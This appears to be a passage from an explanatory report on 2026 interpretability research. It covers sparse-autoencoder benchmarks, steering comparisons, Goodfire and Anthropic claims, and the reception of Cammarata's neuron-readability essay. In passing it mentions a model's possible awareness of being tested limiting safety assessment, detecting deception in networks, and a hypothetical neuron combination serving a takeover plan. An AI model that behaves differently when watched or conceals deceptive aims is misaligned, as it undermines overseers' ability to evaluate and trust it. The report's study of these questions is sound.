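| Targeted probe perturbation | Does removing one concept's features leave related concepts intact? | Should not be used |

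### Who wins on SAEBench?

SAEBench comes closest to a direct contest between institutions, because it compares seven autoencoder designs from several of them. These include Anthropic's version of the standard autoencoder, OpenAI's TopK, two designs from Google DeepMind, and BatchTopK from MATS. The Matryoshka autoencoder, by Bart Bussmann, Nanda and others, performed best overall. It learns broad and specific features together, so a feature for mammals is less likely to miss pigs because they have their own feature.

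Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on five of the eight tests, although BatchTopK was better at rebuilding activations. The standard design did worse than the others on five tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained all seven designs themselves, mostly on the small Gemma 2 2B, so they compared the designs rather than what each laboratory can build with its own staff and computers. The standard design's low scores therefore don't show that Anthropic trains poor autoencoders.

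Their result looks weaker after the audit. Two of Matryoshka's five wins were on the tests that Chanin says nobody should use. An autoencoder's scores on both tests could get worse with more training. Chanin also built an autoencoder that recovers known artificial features perfectly, but the spurious correlations test ranked it below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. At one common setting, targeted probe perturbation gave the same autoencoder scores that varied by 23% of their average when Chanin changed only the random seed.

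The other three wins are on better tests, so Matryoshka may still be the best of the seven designs. The benchmark is much less reliable for measuring small improvements. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders three times each, and on several tests each round of training produced a different winner. A researcher who ran such a test once could easily report an improvement that was due to luck. The most important work on SAEBench in 2026 has therefore been on the tests, not on raising the scores.

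Another 2026 study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, questions whether an autoencoder must learn meaningful features to score well. The researchers left part of each autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. When a probe could use five features, these partly random autoencoders scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones, so most of the score did not depend on trained features.

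### How does AxBench compare steering methods?

SAEBench mostly compares sparse autoencoders with each other, so even its winner might be worse than a much simpler tool. *AxBench* (2025) compares them with simpler tools directly, and its main result is that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering large language models. Its authors include Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora, Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, several of them at Stanford.

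The benchmark covers steering and concept detection. For steering, a method has to make a model bring a given concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. As *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes, a language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

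score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat the concept and ignore the instruction. For detection, a method has to distinguish text that contains the concept from text that doesn't.

According to Chanin's summary, steering with sparse autoencoders worked less well than asking for the concept in the prompt. It also worked less well than difference-in-means, which takes the average activations on text with the concept, subtracts the average on text without it, and steers along the resulting direction. Calculating that direction from labelled examples takes minutes, whereas training an autoencoder takes a lot of computation.

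In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the comparison was unfair to autoencoders. An autoencoder has thousands of features, and the result depends on which one researchers choose for each concept. When they chose and labelled features with a supervised procedure, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's weights. This suggests that the autoencoder often contains a useful feature that the original labels didn't identify. But finding it took supervision, and one of the main attractions of sparse autoencoders is that they don't need it.

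It is hard to say who leads on AxBench now, because researchers have changed the test to suit their own experiments. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reports 0.914 for LoRA and 0.867 for a simpler add-on across 500 concepts, but it uses shorter answers than the official leaderboard and different instructions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) puts its own new method first among those it tested, on 50 concepts and three models. Its ranking stayed the same when the researchers required a minimum standard of fluency and relevance. Strong steering still tends to damage the answer, and when they raised the minimum to 1.7 out of 2, no concept remained on which every method passed.

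### Does losing to a simple probe matter?

Results for detection are similar. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes trained on autoencoder features with plain probes trained on the original activations. They tested conditions in which the features might have helped, such as few examples, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. Chanin reports that the plain probes did better in all of them.

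Google DeepMind's interpretability team then published its own negative results in 2025. According to Chanin, the team's experiments on a safety-related detection task agreed with the findings on probes and steering. In the title of its report, the team also said it was giving sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The team had more to lose than most from this admission, because it had invested heavily in Gemma Scope.

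Defenders of autoencoders can reply that these tests measure usefulness rather than understanding. A plain probe can detect a concept well because it can draw on every neuron in a layer, but it reveals little about how the layer is organised. Autoencoders are meant to find features that nobody has named in advance, and doing worse than a probe at detecting an already named concept is no evidence that they fail at this.

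SAEBench gives this reply some support. When Karvonen and colleagues limited probes to a few input values, autoencoder features worked much better than individual neurons. Concepts were therefore easier to find in the features, although a probe with access to the whole layer would have detected them better.

However, the reply doesn't explain the MIB results. Swapping a variable inside a model tests what the model uses, and autoencoder features did no better than neurons on that test. Researchers had proposed the variables, so the models may divide up the tasks differently. But until someone shows that autoencoder features match the models' own divisions, it is reasonable to treat them as a source of hypotheses rather than a list of what a network represents.

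### What do Goodfire's results measure?

Goodfire has made two prominent performance claims in 2026. Both concern tasks that people outside interpretability care about, so neither fits the benchmarks above. The same distinction between usefulness and understanding applies to them.

In April, Pearce and colleagues published *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*. Genetic variants are differences in DNA between individuals, and 4.2 million is the number of variants covered, not a measure of accuracy. "State-of-the-art" means that the predictions beat earlier ones on some measure, but the title doesn't specify the measure or the earlier methods. The claim also comes from Goodfire itself. The strongest check would be for geneticists outside the company to test the predictions on variants whose effects were established after the predictions were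 made.

Even a large lead in accuracy would show only that a network contains useful information about DNA and that Goodfire can extract it. The claim that the predictions are interpretable needs a separate test. Researchers could change the features named in an explanation and see whether the prediction changes as expected, or have biologists check explanations for variants whose mechanism they already know. Goodfire's discovery that a model was detecting Alzheimer's disease from the length of DNA fragments is better evidence of understanding, because it identified what the model relied on.

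The other claim, from February, is that interpretability can reduce hallucinations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues trained a language model using rewards from a probe that reads a frozen copy of the model to detect false statements. The natural measure of success is how often the trained model makes false statements, as judged by something other than the probe.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Comparing the trained model with the original shows whether the training worked, but almost any reasonable training against hallucinations might help. To show that interpretability made the difference, researchers would have to repeat the training with a reward from another source, such as a second language model that checks facts, using the same amount of computation. As with the genetics result, Goodfire ran the project and announced the result itself, so an independent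 replication would be valuable.

Fewer hallucinations are an improvement in performance, but the more fundamental finding is that the probe works at all. If a frozen copy of a model carries a signal that a statement is false, the original may have contained that information and made the statement anyway. A lower hallucination rate doesn't explain where the signal comes from or why the model didn't use it.

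### What can a benchmark win establish?

A win on a well-designed benchmark shows that a method beats the others entered, on the chosen measure and models. Such a win is better evidence for a method than a few examples picked by its inventors, especially when the organisers keep the test data private, as they do for MIB. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for interpretability claims that a test could prove wrong, and benchmarks at least provide such tests.

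A win is much weaker evidence of which institution leads, partly because few institutions compete. Four teams entered the 2025 competition across both tracks. Neither Mueller and colleagues nor Arad and colleagues included Anthropic's circuit tracing or Goodfire's parameter decomposition in their comparisons. The benchmark uses only open-weight models, so nobody can enter a result about Claude's internals. Anthropic's and Goodfire's absence from the top of the table is therefore not evidence that their methods are worse.

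The people who build a benchmark often do well on it themselves. Geiger helped create both MIB and the rotation method that won one of its tracks. Belinkov helped organise the 2025 competition and was on the team that did especially well on CMD. Karvonen and Nanda worked on both SAEBench and the Matryoshka autoencoder. In a small field this is hard to avoid, and there is no sign that anyone cheated. But people tend to test for the qualities they think are important, and they design their methods to have the same qualities.

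Benchmarks also measure how well methods answer questions that researchers have already asked. No leaderboard would have recognised Elhage and colleagues' discovery of induction heads, or the MIT group's discovery that models represent the days of the week as a circle. Such discoveries are a large part of leadership in fundamental research. Benchmarks are stronger evidence of who leads in deciding what counts as a good explanation and in exposing methods that fall short. Universities and non-profit groups have done most of that work, including finding the faults in their own tests.

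## How are announcements used to claim leadership, and can outsiders check them?

Companies announce interpretability research to investors, customers and job applicants as well as to other researchers. Outsiders can check a claim if the company names its papers, studies a model whose parameters are public, and explains what it counted as a success. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in an essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", that most neurons in large language models make sense as they are. Some OpenAI employees called the essay historic, while leading interpretability researchers thought it was much less significant. Outsiders can repeat much of the work because Cammarata studied open-weight models, but he released his headline figures before the technical details behind them.

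### What do Goodfire and Anthropic say about themselves?

In April 2025, Goodfire wrote that its researchers "helped found the field of mechanistic interpretability" and had written three of the field's most-cited papers. Goodfire's *About Us* credits them with introducing work on sparse autoencoders, labelling features automatically, and extracting knowledge from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. In a job advertisement, *General Interest (Senior Leadership)*, Goodfire says its founders "helped pioneer the field of interpretability at OpenAI and Google DeepMind".

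Much of this accurately describes the staff. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, Lee Sharkey worked on one of the two papers that popularised sparse autoencoders, and Tom McGrath co-wrote a paper on AlphaZero. But they did that work before Goodfire existed, so it is evidence of the people the company attracted rather than of research it funded. The job advertisement is also wrong about the founders, because only McGrath came from a large laboratory and none came from OpenAI.

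The claim about citations would be easy to check if Goodfire had named the three papers, the database, the date and the cut-off for "most-cited", such as the top ten or the top hundred.

Anthropic is more restrained in its own job advertisement, which doesn't claim that the team founded the field. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* lists the team's main papers, which readers can look up, and adds that they build on work its members did before Anthropic, including the original Circuits articles. Anthropic and Goodfire therefore both draw credit from research done at OpenAI. An interviewer has also introduced Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as one of the field's founding figures. These descriptions can all be true at once, so they don't help to rank the organisations.

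The Anthropic advertisement overstates in a different way, by presenting superposition as the reason neurons can't be interpreted on their own. Researchers still dispute this, and Cammarata's essay denies it.

Lists of publications can also overstate a company's role. Goodfire's *Research* page includes *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the shared research agenda. Goodfire had an author on the paper, but Sharkey and colleagues came from more than a dozen organisations, and both lead authors worked elsewhere at the time. Counting the entries on the page would give Goodfire as much credit for this paper as for one it had produced alone.

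Claims to be first are even harder to check. In its February 2026 funding announcement, Goodfire called its work on Alzheimer's disease the first major finding in natural science to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Biologists can test the finding by checking whether DNA fragment lengths also distinguish patients from healthy people in new samples. To check that it was the first major one, they would also have to agree on which earlier findings count as major.

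Praise from others is not always independent. Dario Amodei endorsed Goodfire in the announcement of a funding round in which Anthropic invested. Cammarata endorsed Goodfire in its 2024 announcement, which described him as formerly of OpenAI, and he later went to work for Goodfire. Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, calls Goodfire the leading AI interpretability research company. That may be right, but Goodfire has few rivals among specialised companies, and the description doesn't compare it with the teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

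### What does Cammarata's essay argue?

Cammarata returned to the neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He and his colleagues had used it in 2020 as an example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things. He now thinks it responds to a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

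Two objects nearly always have something in common, so finding a shared shape proves little. Cammarata's other examples are better evidence. HeadTopics reports that the neuron also responds to a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner, and that round shapes inhibit it. The response to the pool table would be unexpected if the neuron simply detected cats and cars. Hindustan Times adds that the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face.

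An invented example in Dean Ball's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in Hyperdimensional, shows why such predictions matter. Ball imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. He uses it to illustrate a pattern that people might overlook. But Italy produces so many things that "made in Italy" would fit many random lists. To test the idea, a researcher would have to check whether the neuron also fires for Italian goods that weren't on the list, and whether it fires for sports cars made elsewhere.

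The V shape doesn't fully explain the real neuron either. The images that Olah and colleagues generated to excite it contained whiskers and shiny car bodies, which a pure V detector would not need. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. This fits the 2020 images better. It also makes the disagreement partly one of definition, because a neuron that responds to a feature shared by cats and cars still detects both.

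Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. A neuron learns one thing during training and then extends to related cases, as a branch grows smaller branches. In his example, a neuron in a language model learns to detect the letters "iy", then the word "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had combined a pair of letters with an unrelated phrase.

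Training might produce this because a neuron has the same kind of effect on later layers whatever makes it fire, so the network can reuse it wherever that effect is helpful. For example, "diy" and "do it yourself" call for similar predictions about the next words. Cammarata therefore describes neurons as controlling what passes through the network, and thinks researchers should ask what a neuron lets through instead of which object it represents.

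Superposition would also make neurons respond to several things, but by combining unrelated features in the same neurons. If it is the main cause, researchers have to separate the features before they can interpret the network, whereas they can study the neurons directly if the main cause is recursive generalization.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about training. If a neuron generalises, each new meaning it acquires should be close to one it already has. The Pythia models would be good for testing this, because EleutherAI saved them at many stages of training.

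Cammarata also blames poor tools, poor descriptions and networks that learned badly. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired mostly for "pr" but also for some Bengali text and for web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. He expected an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". Someone who looked only at the raw text would have given the neuron three meanings.

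From these cases he argues more broadly that ordinary scientific study should work on neural networks because they group things by similarity. Each neuron that researchers understand narrows the possibilities for the neurons connected to it, as a solved clue does in a crossword. Understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than looking for a single concept, such as deception, among neurons that nobody has identified. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, possibly soon, but he calls this last step highly speculative.

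Other researchers had already found support for working with neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which first appeared in January 2026, reports that a researcher needs no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features to account for a behaviour. This supports Cammarata's case for dropping the autoencoder, but it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, since a small circuit could consist of neurons that each have several meanings.

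### Did the share of readable neurons really rise from 1.7% to 90%?

Three figures from the essay spread widely, and they measure different things:

| | GPT-2 XL in 2023 | GPT-2 XL in 2026 | Qwen3-32B in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| What Cammarata counted | Neurons | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| What was examined | All 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 | A preliminary audit |
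| Test | A label predicts when the neuron fires | The neuron has one main meaning | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The 2023 figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, read passages that made a neuron fire and wrote a short label for it. It then used only the label to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word of other passages. The label's score was the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activations. A perfect label would score 1, and a label with a score of 0.7 would account for about half the variation. According to HeadTopics, the 1.7% result came from the project's most generous measure.

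The sample of 500 is large enough for the 2026 figure. If the sample is random and 70% of the neurons in it pass, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.020

Cammarata found that about 350 of the 500 neurons in the sample met the new test. The 95% margin of error is about four percentage points, so the share for the whole network should lie between about 66% and 74%. If only 1.7% of the network's neurons met the test, a sample of 500 would contain eight or nine of them, so luck can't explain finding 350.

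The network hasn't changed since 2023 either, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from the test and the tools. Under the old test, GPT-4 might have labelled the "pr" neuron "words beginning with pr" and then predicted no activity for the Bengali text or the coded addresses. Those misses would have lowered the score, even though the neuron has one main function. The old test therefore counted some orderly neurons as failures. The new test is looser, and a person or a model must decide which of a neuron's other triggers count as related to its main one.

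Mistakes in that decision could matter more than the sampling error. Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewers recognise every neuron that has one meaning but also wrongly accept 30% of those that have several. If the true share is t, the share they accept is

t + 0.3(1 − t)

which equals 70% when t is about 57%. The error is 13 percentage points, three times the margin from sampling, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

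Better tools can change the result in either direction. A modern language model can decode Base64 and read Bengali, so it will find real connections that GPT-4 or a human reader missed. It is also better at inventing a plausible theme for an arbitrary list. Only predictions about new text can distinguish real connections from invented ones, and the stricter 2023 method was designed to test such predictions.

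The step from 70% to 90% involves a different model and a different unit, the neuron pole. A pole is one end of a neuron's range of activity, positive or negative. The neurons in GPT-2 can hardly go below zero, so they effectively have one pole. Those in Qwen3-32B can produce large activations of either sign, and the two signs may mean different things. A neuron that responds to legal language with strongly positive activation and to cookery with strongly negative activation would count as two poles with one meaning each, but an older audit might have classified it as polysemantic.

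If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons. The poles probably aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Larger models may also have clearer neurons, as Cammarata believes, because they have enough neurons for each to be more specialised. To find out, someone would have to apply the same test to the same kind of unit, either poles or whole neurons, in both models.

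The rest of the Qwen3-32B audit is more favourable to Cammarata than the headline figure. About 7% of poles have two functions that he considers related, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4% of them. HeadTopics notes that these figures depend on his choice of thresholds. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and has promised a companion paper with the details.

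That paper will matter more than the essay to anyone who wants to check the numbers. Two days after the essay came out, Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) reported that the paper would describe the experiments on language models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* also describes the paper as forthcoming. Without it, researchers can repeat the general approach but can't tell whether they are applying the same rule.

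### How did other researchers respond?

The warmest praise came from employees of OpenAI, where Cammarata used to work. Ball wrote that it might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Another employee, who posts as roon and had heard about the results from Cammarata beforehand, thought people might remember it as a major moment in science. In a longer article, Ball was more careful, warning that Cammarata may be wrong, or may have made a real discovery and misjudged what it means.

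Specialists were less enthusiastic. The commentator Evžen Wybitul, quoted by thezvi, complained that half the posts he saw came from overjoyed OpenAI staff outside interpretability, and half from interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely fine. Leo Gao, who had defended the goal of fully understanding networks, was in the second group. His muted reaction is informative because Cammarata's claim, if correct, would greatly help the programme Gao supports.

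Nanda made the most detailed objections. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. This is a serious problem for the 70% and 90% figures, which depend on that definition, but less of one for the cat-and-car neuron, because outsiders can check the images themselves.

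He also doubts that understanding neurons one at a time would be enough. In a deliberately absurd example, he told Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Even if researchers labelled every neuron correctly, they would still not know what combinations of neurons do. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion possible pairs, not counting larger groups.

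Cammarata's essay gives a partial answer. He wants to study the connections between neurons and expects each explanation to make the next one easier, but he has not yet shown that this works for a complicated behaviour such as deception. In his revision of 30 October, he also conceded a point to critics of the cat-and-car example. An audit of single neurons can't settle the remaining dispute, which is about how far the results extend.

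Nanda has a stake in the argument too, because he had already led his team away from the most ambitious form of interpretability. His objections may still be right, and anyone can check the one about loose definitions.

thezvi takes a middle position. He considers the essay good work that should make people expect more neurons to have a central meaning, but he rejects the comparison between 1.7% and 90%, and he doesn't think interpretability is close to a solution. On present evidence, this is the most reasonable reading. The reinterpretation of famous examples is the strongest part of the essay, the percentages are promising but hard to compare, and the forecast that the whole problem may soon be solved has little support yet.

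### Why do claims grow as they spread?

Second-hand coverage of Cammarata's essay made a stronger claim than the essay did and dropped most of its qualifications. Cammarata called his argument a working hypothesis and his audit preliminary. In a post promoting the essay, he predicted that researchers would achieve ambitious interpretability before it was most needed, perhaps in the near future. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215* then reported that someone had more or less worked out how to read the minds of AI models and that AI was now much less likely to kill everyone.

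Anthropic's workspace paper had a similar reception in July. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes headlines that presented it as the closest evidence so far that AI might be developing consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues took no position on whether Claude has experiences. The column is sceptical of the headlines but suggests that researchers may have found the first way to see what a model is thinking before it answers. Anthropic had already done this on a smaller scale in 2025, when it found features for a rhyme before Claude wrote the line.

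Exaggerated claims can also reach governments. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told policymakers that advocates of AI safety guidelines often mention the "black box" problem, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm used this claim to argue that open-source models were trustworthy. Nothing published that year came close to justifying the claim. OpenAI's project had found good labels for 1.7% of the neurons in an old model, and Anthropic's best-known result was about a language model with a single layer.

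Researchers disagreed about who was responsible. In a forum discussion the following year, one of them pointed out that Anthropic's interpretability team had never said the problem was solved, and that Olah had told The New York Times that many challenges remained. A critic of the laboratories accepted this, but replied that when governments believe a problem has been solved, researchers should ask where the idea came from. Andreessen Horowitz is responsible for its own statement, but an AI company can make such mistakes less likely by stating a result's limits in the announcement itself, where journalists and lobbyists will see them.

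### What makes company research hard to check?

Companies have a financial reason to present their results favourably. Goodfire sells tools for understanding and changing models, and those tools are worth more if models can be understood. However, parts of the essay do not serve Goodfire's interests. On its *About Us* page, the company boasts of its researchers' work on sparse autoencoders, which Cammarata now considers less necessary than people thought. He also rejected a conclusion from his own best-known paper. People seldom do that for publicity alone, so it is a modest reason to take him seriously.

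Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public made its interests clearer. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company expects the market to reward reliable and trustworthy AI, but told investors that the returns on its safety work were uncertain. Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on that work, though it had said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Outsiders can't tell whether that week was typical, or how much of that computing power went to interpretability.

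A document's tone also depends on its purpose. Anthropic tells job applicants that mechanistic understanding is the most robust way to make advanced systems safe. It told investors that its models' possible awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. Both statements may be sincere, but a company can face legal claims for hiding risks from investors and faces no comparable penalty for optimism in a job advertisement.

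Selective publication is a less obvious problem. A researcher who examines a hundred neurons and describes the five clearest can be honest about each one and still give a misleading impression of the rest. Cammarata's random sample is a good defence against this, at least for GPT-2 XL. He chose his individual stories about "iy" and "pr" because they were striking, so they offer no such protection. The same applies to Anthropic's best-known examples of circuit tracing.

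Outsiders can look for the missing cases only if they have access to the model. Anyone can download InceptionV1 and inspect its cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55. GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B are also public. But if Anthropic reported that 90% of neurons in Claude had one main function, no outsider could check the figure on a new sample of neurons. Goodfire's dependence on models released by others is usually a disadvantage, but it makes the company's claims easier to test.

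Little of this work goes through peer review before the public hears about it. According to HeadTopics, Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, cited this as a reason for caution about the essay. Reviewers would probably have asked for a definition of "one main job" and a list of the neurons in the sample. They would have been less likely to inspect hundreds of neurons themselves, so peer review would have improved the essay without confirming its figures.

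### What is the case for publishing quickly on a company's website?

A conference can take months to review a paper, and the field changes so quickly that the result may be out of date by then. Cammarata's essay drew detailed objections within days, and he revised the account of its central example 15 days after publication. Anthropic's researchers similarly corrected their *Mathematical Framework* article, posting new diagrams beside the faulty originals.

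Web pages also have room for more evidence. A reader who sees a few hundred images can judge much better whether a neuron detects V shapes than one who sees only the handful that fit in a conference paper. Companies can also publish negative results that a journal might reject as uninteresting, as Google DeepMind's team did with sparse autoencoders. An early essay lets other groups start testing an idea before the full paper is ready.

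These advantages depend on someone doing the checking. The images behind the cat-and-car neuron became public in 2020, but Cammarata didn't reconsider them until more than six years later. A correction also reaches fewer people than the original announcement. Readers who saw the claim in mid-October that AI's mind was now legible are unlikely to have read the revision at the end of the month.

### What would stricter standards require?

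Some researchers have proposed ways to make interpretability claims easier to test. In 2026, Lee, Liu and colleagues argued that researchers should make claims that an experiment could prove wrong. Another group studied sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights and found that common overall scores often could not show whether an autoencoder had captured anything complex that a network had learned. They recommended comparing every result with a suitable null model, a network where the effect should be absent.

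Applied to Cammarata's audit of GPT-2 XL, these ideas would require Goodfire to release fairly ordinary material:

| What Goodfire would publish | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| The addresses of all 500 neurons and the method of choosing them | Whether the sample was random |
| The rule for "one main meaning", with borderline cases | Whether a second team reaches a similar percentage |
| Labels written before the neurons see new text | Whether the labels predict anything |
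| The same audit on a version with random weights | How often the method finds meanings that training did not create |
| The 150 or so neurons that failed | What the method leaves unexplained |

Language has patterns of its own, so a neuron in an untrained network with random weights may respond mainly to one word by chance. Its label could be correct even though the network had learned nothing. If the trained network scored 70% in the audit, that result would be much less impressive if the random network scored 60% than if it scored 5%.

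None of this would need secret information or much computing power, because GPT-2 XL is small and public. It would mainly take time, since a second team would have to label the same neurons without seeing the first team's answers, and Goodfire would have to publish the cases where the two teams disagreed. Goodfire could release the essay first and add this material later, if it kept dated versions and posted failed replications beside the original claim. Review could then continue for as long as people used the result, without delaying the essay.

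To test a claim about a closed model, outsiders would need to choose their own prompts and neurons and run the test through a service that kept the parameters private, as the developers of NDIF have suggested. Published data would not be enough, because the company would still have chosen which activations to release. Without such a service, Nanda could repeat Anthropic's workspace experiments on Qwen but not on Claude, and he couldn't tell why some failed.
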